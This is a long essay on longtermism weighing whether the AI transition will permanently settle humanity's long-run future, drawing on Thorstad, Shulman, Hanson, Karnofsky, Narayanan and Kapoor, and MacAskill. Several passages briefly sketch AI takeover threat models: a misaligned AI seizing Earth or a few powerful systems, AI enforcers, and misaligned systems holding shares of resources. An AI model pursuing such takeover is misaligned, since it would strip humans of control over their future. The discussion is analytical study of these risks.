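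Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument models a society that divides its work between consumption and safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more worth protecting, so a society that allocates its resources optimally will spend more and more on safety. Under certain conditions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this probably the best argument for the time of perils but objects that pessimists fear new technology more than consumption. More safety research also does not always make people safer, because technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it. And real countries may not allocate resources optimally, since each would prefer that others pay for everyone's protection.

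Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates natural existential risk in the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that an AI able to take over the Earth would fail to reach a colony on Mars. Settling other star systems might protect people better, but spreading that far would take many thousands of years.

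### Aligned AI as a way out

These objections leave out the reason that matters most for the claim about the AI transition, which is that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote in both versions of the paper. He sets it aside, saying that the questions it raises are too difficult to address in one paper.

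Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, argued in the comments under the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He thinks cheap detection and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases, aligned AI would block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He also expects the world to move between unstable arrangements until it reaches a stable one. He puts the chance of a robustly safe state above 50%, and says Thorstad's argument needs near-certainty that no such state will come.

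In a partial answer to another commenter in the same discussion, Thorstad says humanity has a chance of surviving for ever only if the risk keeps falling indefinitely, at an exponential rate or faster, and falls quickly enough from the start. He accepts that this may happen but asks what would cause it. The risk does not have to fall exponentially, since a risk that falls with the inverse square of time also leaves a good chance of surviving for ever. His request for a cause is fair, and Shulman's list sketches one. Thorstad's paper also treats it as implausible that institutions founded today will still have descendants millions of years from now. *AGI and Lock-in* bears directly on his argument because it describes how such institutions could last.

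Shulman's point about near-certainty depends on the difference between a constant risk and an unknown one. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, uses an estimate of a 0.1% chance of extinction per year from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. At that rate, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than one in 22,000. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the estimate is at least ten times too high, and at a tenth of the rate the chance of survival is about 37%. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18%. Averaging the rates first would give only about 0.4%. Over long periods, the expected chance of survival comes almost entirely from the possibility that the risk is low.

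Other commenters on Thorstad's post made the related point that people who survive eighty centuries mostly live in a world that was safer than they feared. This is correct, but survival is evidence about which kind of world the survivors are in and does not make that world safer.

Averaging can also mislead. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 20% in every century and an even chance that it is close to zero in every century. On average, the risk this century is about 10% and the chance of a very long future is about one half, so cutting the risk now looks immensely valuable. But if the risk is 20% every century, people who escape this century's catastrophe will soon meet another, and if it is close to zero, there is almost no risk to cut. Cutting the risk now has the large payoff only if the world is dangerous now and safe afterwards. One commenter described the averaging as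 borrowing the reduction in risk from one world and the long future from the other. A participant in the thread *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* similarly suspects that preventing extinction now mostly delays it slightly.

AI could make ours such a world. *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes a risk that recurs every year, such as nuclear war, from a risk attached to a single transition. Superintelligent AI may kill everyone when it first arrives, but if it does not, that danger may be over. A commenter under Thorstad's post adds that any later, hostile AI would have to defeat the first one, which would have a head start. Engineered plagues and wars would still threaten later centuries unless AI suppressed them too.

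*Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, which its author calls a subjective judgement. Even a chance that small would make survival very valuable. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving the transition by two percentage points. If survivors then have a 5% chance of lasting a billion years, the cut adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million centuries, which is worth 10,000 centuries like the present one. Thorstad's model therefore shows that reducing AI risk has little value only if one is almost sure that lasting safety will never come.

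The same 5% is far too low to support the claim that good outcomes are permanent. It implies that 19 out of 20 safe transitions would still lead to a later catastrophe. Shulman's estimate is much higher, but a chance only a little above half would leave people who had just survived the transition about as unsure of humanity's ultimate fate as of a coin toss. The stakes of the transition can be enormous even if a good result doesn't settle the long-run future.

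### Societies that stay open on purpose

A good future could also stay unsettled because the people in it want it that way. People who want to do what is best, but know they may be wrong about what that is, have a reason to keep the ability to change course. Most past societies approved of practices that later generations found appalling, and people today probably make mistakes they cannot see. Ord therefore suggests that after humanity reaches existential security, it should reflect for a long time on what kind of future to aim for before doing anything irreversible.

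An agent with a fixed aim has no reason to leave that aim open to change. If an AI wants only to fill the universe with one kind of object, changing its goal would lead to fewer of those objects, a loss by its present standards. It would therefore want to protect its goal, just as a dictator who wanted his family to rule for ever would want to protect the succession. This tendency has exceptions. A dictator may be unsure what is good and choose to reflect, while sincere reformers may feel so certain that they fix their values at once.

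An open society leaves the long-run future unsettled only if nobody can predict where its reflection will lead. Finnveden and colleagues allow that careful inquiry might always lead to similar conclusions, in which case an outside observer could predict today what even a very open society would decide. If inquiry could lead to different conclusions, and some of the resulting futures would be far better than others, much of the long-run future would still be unsettled even after a transition that went well.

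A society could also fix its basic rules permanently to rule out certain disasters, and leave most other questions open for later generations. Those rules would need to be very stable, because people who favour openness have to defend it in every generation, whereas a group that wants to end it has to succeed only once. An open society might also be at greater risk than a closed one, because it would let people develop new ideas and technologies and form new centres of power, some of which might turn against it.

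### A defended good order

A good order might, however, be able to defend itself as well as a bad one, since the same methods would work for both. If there are stable good arrangements for the world to settle into, as Shulman thinks, then a good future would also have to arrive only once to last. The long-run outcome would then depend on which kind of stable order came first.

A good order would be harder to preserve than a tyranny in some ways, because a tyrant could watch everyone all the time, ban philosophy and design citizens to be obedient, and a good order probably would not. But it might not need these measures to last. The catastrophes that threaten it come from a short list of causes, and enforcing a few worldwide bans might prevent most of them. Its citizens would also have more reason to support it than a tyrant's subjects would have to support the tyrant.

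The harder problem is that an institution strong enough to enforce such bans is worth capturing. Suppose it cut the hazard of weapons and hostile AI from 1% to 0.0001% per century, but created a 0.1% chance per century that somebody would seize it and rule through it. The total hazard would be about 0.1% per century, and the good order would last 1,000 centuries on average. To make it last longer, the institution's designers would have to make capture far less likely, perhaps by dividing authority among several bodies and using AI systems that refused illegal orders. Somebody could also take control of a tyrant's enforcers, but if the new ruler were another tyrant, the long-run future would be about as bad as before.

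## The case that the transition leaves the future open

AI could change nearly everything about how people live and still leave the largest questions about the long-run future undecided. People who expect this argue that rivalry will continue, that societies absorb new technology slowly, or that past attempts to lock in a particular future failed. Some of these arguments imply that the transition settles nothing, while others imply only that the long-run future will be settled later than many longtermists expect.

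### Rivalry without a winner

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people who predict lock-in move too quickly from immortality to permanent rule. AI systems might never die, but Hanson points out on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that until recently biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. Values can also change over a long life. Firms, cities and nations outlive their members, yet their goals change. For one set of values to prevail forever, some power would have to keep its values stable and impose them on everyone else. Hanson finds only one scenario in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* that might produce such a power, in which a single AI improves itself until it outmatches all of humanity, and he has long doubted that this will happen.

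He also expects any ruler of the Earth to meet rival alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so he thinks no rule could last for ever. This adds little to his case, because almost anyone would count a billion years of unbroken rule as lock-in.

Hanson expects the economy to be transformed, with many competitors coming out of the transition rather than one ruler. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply to him, quotes his forecast that some time in the next few centuries the world will go through a transition lasting about a decade, after which the economy may double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now.

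Eric Schliesser defends a similar view in his review of MacAskill's book for Crooked Timber. MacAskill compares the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when many philosophies competed before Chinese culture became more rigid. Schliesser replies that the same age is known as the Warring States period, and that Renaissance Italy also combined new ideas with constant war between small states. He concludes that many values coexist more easily without an empire, and that anyone worried about lock-in should study the institutions that prevent empires. He also objects that the argument for everlasting AI-run institutions assumes that most great powers will agree to set one up, an assumption he considers utopian.

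The argument in MacAskill's later essay for Forethought does not depend on that agreement. One country could use AI to make its own constitution permanent, then either become dominant or keep its share of the world. Two rivals could also sign a treaty that binds them indefinitely, if each could verify that the other's military and police AI systems would obey it.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, answered an earlier critique by Hanson. He accepts that rivalry is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, since a government with complete control at home could still lose a war. But he gives three reasons why war between societies might end:

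- AI might speed up research so much that whoever built it first, even by a few months, would gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries.
- Powers that saw this coming might divide the galaxy between them and promise never to enter one another's territory.
- Settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

Only the first of these produces a winner. In the other two cases, many powers survive, but the future may still be settled. MacAskill notes that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever owns them first could keep them indefinitely. The method of handing them out, whether by auction or first come, first served, would then shape the balance of power for as long as civilisation lasts. But a permanent advantage for defenders would have to survive every later invention, whereas the advantage of castles and trenches lasted only until attackers found new weapons.

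Hanson and Karnofsky continued the argument in the comments on Overcoming Bias. Hanson could see only two routes to lock-in: a government of the whole civilisation, or a large advantage for defenders combined with a single government in each defended area. He asked Karnofsky to show that one of them was likely. Karnofsky had relied heavily on digital people, minds that run on computers, because whoever controlled the server could reset their world whenever something important changed. Hanson thought this was irrelevant, because a society that froze itself would fall behind its rivals.

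Karnofsky replied that freezing a society might not make it much less competitive. A ruler could reset people's minds and keep the results of their research. Modern states have differed greatly in ideology and in respect for human rights while remaining economically and militarily competitive, so a regime may be able to lock in a great deal without falling behind. Defenders would need only enough of an advantage that rivals would prefer to settle empty space.

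Karnofsky's examples show that competition leaves rulers some freedom, which is enough to make lock-in possible without a world government. They do not show that lock-in is likely, which is what Hanson had asked for. Karnofsky himself lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this century is the most important one.

### Competition can settle the future too

Karnofsky divides the possible futures into three kinds. In *full discretionary lock-in*, governments fix whatever features of society they choose. In *predictable competitive dynamics*, nobody chooses the outcome, but military rivalry favours the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings until they fill most of the galaxy. In *true dynamism*, people remain free and events stay unpredictable, perhaps because someone has taken measures to prevent the other two outcomes and to enforce some diversity and even randomness.

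Hanson's forecast is closest to the second kind. In *On Evolved Values*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that evolution selects for behaviour that leaves many descendants. Humans do this through a jumble of habits and desires that they only partly understand. Given enough further selection, he expects our descendants, biological or artificial, to know plainly that they value having more descendants. Government rules about who may reproduce would not prevent this, because selection would then favour those best at winning the government's approval. Only a civilisation-wide government strong enough to stop most change could prevent it, and Hanson thinks such a society might slowly rot.

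If Hanson is right, we can already predict much of the long-run future, so the transition would have little left to settle. He grants that competition may have several stable end points, and that one of them might happen to serve other values too, though a society could find it hard to stay there. A commenter objects that human cultures have varied far more widely and changed far faster than genetic evolution can explain. Karnofsky's point about modern states also counts against Hanson, because if rivals can differ greatly and still compete, rivalry does not dictate their values.

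Hanson has also described a less settled future with no final victor. In a summary of a recent post, Hanson writes that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. But if each cycle resembled the last, MacAskill would count the world as locked in, because the range of outcomes would be narrow.

So only true dynamism, not rivalry alone, keeps the future open, and it may need protection. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people may have to lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in everything. He suggests measures such as international rules that prevent any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson thinks that a central power strong enough to limit competition in this way would be more dangerous than competition itself, and guesses that values would converge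 much faster under such a power.

Karnofsky argues that even the possibility of true dynamism supports the special importance of this century. If his three kinds of future are equally likely and events this century decide between them, establishing a dynamic world would be among the most important things that ever happened, because the alternative was a galaxy shaped by rulers or by competition. This is a good argument about importance, but it does not show that the future is settled in every case. If a future shaped by rulers or by competition leaves no uncertainty once it arrives, and a dynamic one leaves as much as there is now, then on average two-thirds of today's long-run variance would be settled and a third would remain. Karnofsky adds that the century would matter even if nothing could be locked in, as the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something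 very different.

### A technology like electricity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly but over a long period.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and working practices change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides on the paper give the example of factories, which gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt them around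 the new source of power. Prospect reports two more of their examples. Hospital systems that predict sepsis have often failed when doctors used them on real patients, and self-driving cars have taken far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

They argue that the delay also affects AI research. If developers need experience from real use to improve their systems, each round of progress has to wait until people have widely adopted the last one. Second Thoughts notes a possible reply, that an AI with extreme skill in a field such as programming may have learned general abilities that carry over to other fields without much feedback. A commenter on Crooked Timber makes the related point that a superintelligence might think of a nation's worth of ideas in microseconds but would still have to build prototypes, collect samples and pay for laboratories.

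Slow progress would weaken the usual explanation of how one power comes to dominate. A six-month lead matters enormously if AI soon compresses centuries of research into a few years, but much less if every invention takes decades to spread, because rivals would have time to copy the leader and governments to respond.

#### Evidence on speed

The evidence on adoption is mixed, partly because people measure different things. Narayanan's slides put the share of American adults who use generative AI at 40%, but its share of working hours at only 0.5% to 3.5%. In September 2025, he and Kapoor gave further examples in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose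 them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% in a year.

These figures show that people can have access to a tool without relying on it. They are weaker evidence about the future, because they describe chatbots that a person has to remember to consult, and later systems can carry out long tasks by themselves. Use of reasoning models also rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model for the user, which suggests that better design can sometimes remove an obstacle quickly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, disputes their account of adoption and argues that a change can be slow and still be unlike anything before it.

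Capabilities have grown much faster than adoption. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that an AI system completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts the doubling time of this length since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the measure, cautions against reading it as a forecast of useful work. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, he explains that the tasks are well defined and need little background knowledge, unlike much real work. They also have to be easy to grade, and companies train their models on easily graded tasks. The measure is therefore good evidence of rapid progress on one kind of work, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

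The long-run future depends most on whether AI research speeds itself up. In February 2026, Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that within a year or two the leading American laboratories would each have an effective workforce of tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, mostly AI systems. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on the day this forecast appeared. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that early versions helped engineer the model and that many of the company's researchers described their jobs as fundamentally different from two months before. This is a company's account of its own product, and helping engineers is not the same as doing research without them. The account still makes it harder to accept Narayanan and Kapoor's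 September 2025 judgement that the field was nowhere near self-improving AI.

They do not think their case depends on that judgement. They argue that even a self-improving AI could not remove obstacles outside it, such as regulation, the need to test products on real people, and institutions like hospitals that are slow to change their procedures. In a footnote, however, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself. One participant in the EA Forum thread *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan would change his mind significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026. That would show that people can use the product in daily life, which a benchmark cannot show.

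Forecasts of general AI differ by decades. When MacAskill wrote his essay in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100, which leaves roughly one chance in four that it comes after 2045 or never. Hanson's forecast of the "next few centuries" is later still, while the Foundation for American Innovation expects laboratories to automate much of their research almost at once. Someone could consistently believe both the fast forecast and the slow one, because they are about different events. Laboratories could automate much of AI research while courts, hospitals and building firms changed very little.

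#### What slowness does not rule out

That combination exposes a gap in the argument from slowness. Taking control of the world might not require AI to spread through the whole economy. A government might need only loyal AI soldiers and police, and a hostile AI might need only access to a few powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate answer to these dangers, which is that people can keep AI systems under control without first giving them the right goals. They think such control does not seem especially hard to achieve. They also say that a reader could accept their economic argument and reject this one, in which case slow adoption would offer little reassurance about a takeover.

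The two say they do not know what will follow the world they describe, and they do not claim that the long-run future will stay open. They suggest that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers. If they are right, the long-run future would be settled later and people would have more chances to influence it, but their argument does not show that it will never be settled.

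### Past attempts to fix the future

If the effects of what people do always fade, the AI transition will not settle the long-run future. Longtermists call this the wash-out argument, and MacAskill describes it as one of the most common objections to trying to improve that future. If an arrangement's influence on the value of the future shrinks by 10% each century, only about 0.5% of that influence remains after fifty centuries. The arrangement may matter greatly to the people who live under it, but its founders will have had almost no effect on the far future. People who accept the argument often make an exception for extinction, which nobody can reverse.

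Many past rulers imposed their values but failed to make them last. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and within a few years her successor Elizabeth I had banned the Mass and was executing Catholics. Pol Pot took over Cambodia in the mid-1970s and told his party to purify itself, but his regime lasted less than four years. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, notes that every totalitarian regime that has ended did so because of outside force, resistance at home or a gradual change of values.

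The effects of destruction have sometimes lasted longer than attempts to preserve a society. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a dissenting Christian sect in southern France, began in 1209 and killed about 200,000 people. By 1350 nobody in Europe practised Catharism. The papacy's authority was later challenged, but the sect did not come back. MacAskill uses these cases to show how often powerful people try to entrench their beliefs. They also suggest that removing an option is easier than keeping a society as it is.

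MacAskill replies that influence faded in the past for particular reasons that could stop applying. Most are causes of collapse that Finnveden and colleagues think technology could remove, such as the deaths of rulers, weak control over officials and soldiers, and attacks by rivals. He adds that advanced AI would make leaders less likely to lose influence through their own mistakes. If the loss of influence halved each century, like the hazard in the earlier example, most of the influence would last forever.

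*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023) challenges the argument that technology could end weak control. Dictatorships struggle to collect honest data because officials falsify the figures their careers depend on. Machine learning trained on false figures reproduces the errors and may make them worse, and an authoritarian state has few open critics to point them out. This is a good reason to doubt that today's machine learning will make dictatorships competent, but it applies less to a state that gathers much of its information directly and whose officials are AI systems with no careers to protect.

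Control also requires more than better information. Hanson (2021) argues in *Will tech help totalitarians?* that governments fall when enough people with military power coordinate a rebellion. A totalitarian government therefore tries to stop people from discussing rebellion by controlling schools and news, planting spies among the population, and watching its own officials most closely. Technology could help plotters communicate as well as help the government listen. Past rebellions show that people can evade surveillance by other people, but they are much weaker evidence about a state that no longer needs human soldiers.

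DK2, a commenter on Schliesser's review, raises a different objection: nobody can predict the effects of their actions even a hundred years ahead. On this view, it would have been absurd for a ruler in the year 1000 to try to make people happier today. This differs from the wash-out argument, because an effect can last forever without anyone having foreseen it. If DK2 is right, longtermists may be unable to steer the future well, but the transition could still settle it by accident.

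According to the wash-out argument, then, the transition settles nothing so long as the old causes of change continue. MacAskill's reply shows that they need not continue, but not that they will all end in the coming decades. He expects AI to trigger an explosion of technology that ends them within years or decades. Ageing, unreliable institutions and military rivalry might instead end one at a time, perhaps centuries apart, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace. Until they had all ended, a later generation could still undo what this one had arranged.

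## The case that the transition settles part of the future

If the old causes of change end one at a time, or only in some places, the AI transition could settle some things permanently and leave the rest to later generations. MacAskill defends a view of this kind in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. The title refers to effects that could easily have gone another way, that last for much of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good we should expect the far future to be. He thinks it reasonably likely that events in the lifetimes of people alive today will have such effects.

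### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. This figure is an average over the ways the century could go, so it is consistent with both a one-in-three chance that the century settles everything and a certainty that it settles a third.

His figure rests on a chain of judgements. The essay, which Forethought published, contains no model and gives no probabilities for the separate mechanisms. He thinks AGI will probably arrive this century and will more likely than not set off an explosion of technology and industry. He also thinks this will give some people the means to settle parts of the future, and that some of them will do so. He says he is not confident that the events he describes will occur. Someone who found every step persuasive could still arrive at a tenth or a half, so the number is best read as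 "a good deal, but probably less than half".

Several of the mechanisms would fix one feature of the world and leave others open. For example, people may become able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely, most easily if they are digital minds. A religious zealot could make himself incapable of doubt, and a party loyalist could prove his devotion by making it permanent. Social pressure might lead less extreme people to give themselves an unshakeable horror of whatever their community finds repugnant. If these people also held power and lived indefinitely, their choices would last as long as they did, but anything they had not fixed could still change.

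A society could entrench its values without a dictator. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science progresses mainly because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If moral progress works the same way, it depends on new people who form their own opinions. After AGI, most new minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, so each generation might pass on its moral mistakes intact.

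MacAskill's other figures help to explain why he attributes most of the fall to causes other than catastrophe. For illustration, he uses figures he says are close to his view: humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and the future would then be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%). On these figures, extinction would lose on average only a tenth of the best feasible value, and less if another species or an alien civilisation would take humanity's place. The surviving futures may range from worthless to superb, so most of the variation in value can lie among them.

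### Why MacAskill changed his mind

In his 2020 chapter, MacAskill thought it quite unlikely that he was living at the hinge of history. He used this to argue that people who care impartially about others should generally invest their resources instead of trying to do good immediately. A real return of 5% a year multiplies a sum about 17,000 times over 200 years, which made waiting look attractive. Waiting looks much less attractive if a large part of the future will be settled within decades.

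By 2025 he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he explained the change by distinguishing two ways of making predictions. The "outside view" extends broad trends. On that view, technology has advanced at a fairly steady rate for a century, so one should not expect an explosion, and it would be a strange coincidence to live at the crucial moment. The "inside view" is based on what drives the trends, and sometimes implies that they will break. In early 2020, anyone who took the exponential growth in coronavirus infections seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change.

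MacAskill had been informally comparing the two approaches since he wrote in defence of the first. He found that one group who used the inside view had been right about the pandemic, the arrival of a vaccine, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. Some of them had bet their own money on such predictions and done far better than the market.

This is a weak test. He says he wishes he had done it more formally, and people who keep no written record may remember their successes best. He also acknowledges that superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate at prediction, do not share many of his current views. Most of these cases are forecasts of how quickly something measurable would grow or arrive, so they bear on when AGI will come but hardly at all on whether anything will become permanent once it does.

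His other reasons concern AI directly. Models now do fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, the ability they would need to speed up their own development. Researchers have documented rapid growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Finally, AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so he expects unusually large progress towards AGI in the next five to ten years.

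The investment argument is the most direct response to the low prior, because it gives a concrete reason why these years differ from others. But it favours a short window, because if AGI does not arrive while investment is growing this fast, progress would probably slow and the decisive period might be far away.

MacAskill expects AI to pack at least a century of technological development into a decade. If the years from 1925 to 2025 had passed that quickly, about three months would have separated the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, thought that leaders with 24 hours instead of 13 days would probably have taken much riskier decisions. MacAskill worries that governments will have to settle lasting questions at this speed, even though human institutions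 will not work any faster than they do now. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect slow institutions to hold the technology back. MacAskill accepts this for drug trials and other regulated work, but not for mathematics, computer science or anything else that AI can do mostly through reasoning and simulation.

So his change of mind is mainly about timing. He now thinks a decisive period may be near, but he estimates that about two-thirds of the variance would remain at the end of the century.

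### Futures that are near-best or near-worthless

Many longtermists treat the stakes of the transition as all or nothing. Bostrom's Maxipok principle is that people acting for the good of everyone should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that the principle depends on an unstated assumption, which it calls Dichotomy, that nearly all possible futures are either very good or close to worthless and that nothing people do can lead to a future in between. If this is true, only the chance of a very good future is worth changing.

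Dichotomy is a different claim from permanence. Someone could accept permanence but reject Dichotomy by believing that the transition will fix the future forever at 40% of its potential.

The full paper, Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), splits the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If an action changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, the expected value of the future changes by

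(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving future better. In the paper's example, governments could form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but also lock in more authoritarian rule and make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. With K₀ set to 1 and no other risks, the first term is 0.01 and the second is −0.05. Forming the world government would therefore make the future worse by 0.04, but governments following Maxipok would still do it.

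One reason to believe Dichotomy is that good societies might converge. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. An economic argument supports this. People soon run out of ways to spend more on their own comfort, but they can always spend more on doing good, so in a civilisation with the wealth of many stars, most spending could go towards doing good even if people cared about it only weakly.

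MacAskill and Assadi reply that selfish wishes can also be insatiable. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many star systems as they can, and if many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Moral wishes can also be mistaken, so a rich civilisation might keep building temples to its favoured god. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments because they might change his mind.

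These cases show that wealth and power do not guarantee goodness, which is enough to refute the claim that nearly every decent civilisation ends up near the best. They do not show how common bad or indifferent rulers would be. A commenter on the forum version of the paper thinks that people who want to do what is right, but do not yet know what that is, would tend to agree after pooling their evidence. They might, but they could agree on something false, which would make the future easier to predict without making it near-best.

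Another defence of Dichotomy is that value may have a low ceiling. In one possible future, a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, living in peace on a restored Earth or beyond it if they choose. Most of us would not trade this common-sense utopia for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better, which suggests that it is near the ceiling. If so, most civilisations that survive and avoid disaster might get close to the ceiling too.

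The limit on the value of happiness would have to be low enough for most surviving futures to come near it, but high enough that the present world does not, or there would be little left to gain from survival. Suffering is a harder problem because its badness does not seem to have a similar limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, so on this view the worst possible future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would make human survival bad in expectation. The view would then imply that extinction is better, the opposite of what Maxipok's supporters want. This argument is strong against anyone who accepts a low limit on the value of happiness but no limit on the badness of suffering. It does not work against someone who thinks both are limited, but MacAskill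 and Assadi find a limit on the badness of suffering very implausible.

The third defence is that the best uses of resources might be vastly better than all the others. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever yields the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If ordinary uses are less than a thousandth as good, a future without valorium is almost worthless by comparison, however pleasant it seems to the people in it.

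The evidence on this is slight. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said much the same about the moments of bliss his epilepsy brought him. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people perceive light, sound and weight roughly on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount of sensation, and some research suggests that pleasant feelings behave similarly. Most people would also probably choose ten years as good as their best experiences over a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years of feeling nothing much. The gamble would have the higher expected value if the best possible experience were more than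 a thousand times better than their own best. But humans did not evolve for bliss, so their preferences may be poor evidence about the pleasures other minds could have. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the premise and argue that Dichotomy would not follow from it anyway.

Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who gives some credence to both a two-peaked distribution and one spread across the middle should expect a mixture of the two, which includes futures in the middle. The exception is when the best futures would be enormously better if Dichotomy were true, because those futures would then dominate the average. But the same reasoning would give even more weight to theories with more extreme stakes, and so on without end.

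### Outcomes that are permanent but partial

The simplest objection to Dichotomy is that different groups may divide the universe between them. Suppose that one group holds a share *s* of all the resources within reach and uses them as well as possible, while everyone else wastes theirs. The future is then worth *s* times the best possible future, so a group with two-thirds of the resources produces two-thirds of the possible value. If nobody can take a share from anyone else, this outcome, which is neither a triumph nor a ruin, lasts indefinitely.

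This holds even if valorium exists. If ordinary uses are worth a thousandth of the best use, the future is worth *s* + (1 − *s*)/1,000 of the maximum, or 30.07% when *s* is 30%. At that share, if survival is almost certain, raising *s* by one percentage point adds 1% of the best possible value, while cutting the risk of extinction by one point adds only 0.3%.

The shares will last only if owners can defend them. MacAskill thinks star systems would probably be easier to defend than to conquer, though he is not confident. An attacker would have to move its forces over many light-years, probably in plain view. It would know only where its targets had been years earlier, and the defender could keep moving them at random. A defender could also surround its system with dust, which is devastating to anything travelling near the speed of light, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to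 gain. The division could also happen early, because he estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output could send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

Permanent ownership would not settle everything, because owners could still change how they used their property. MacAskill notes that ideas could spread between territories even if borders never moved. The share *s* in the calculation is the fraction of resources that people use well, so it stays fixed only if the owners' values do too.

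Another commenter on the forum post questions how much the division would matter. If thousands of independent groups each had a 30% chance of using their resources well, the total value would almost always be close to 30% of the maximum. The typical deviation from that average is 23 percentage points with four equal groups, but only about half a point with 10,000. It would then hardly matter which groups got which stars, and the priority would be to survive until the division. This is a good defence of Maxipok, but it depends on the groups being independent. If they all descended from a few countries or companies, or used copies of the same AI system, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and their founders' values would matter enormously.

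The same arithmetic applies if misaligned AI systems end up with part of the resources, for instance because neither they nor humans can defeat the other. The table assumes that humans use their share as well as possible and that value is proportional to the resources used well. It compares a case where the AI systems' share is worthless with one where it is a tenth as valuable as it would be if put to its best use.

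| Human share | Star systems held by humans | Value if the AI share is worthless | Value if the AI share is a tenth as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10²² | 99% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 5 × 10²¹ | 50% | 55% |
| 1% | 10²⁰ | 1% | 10.9% |
| One in a million | 10¹⁶ | 0.0001% | 10% |

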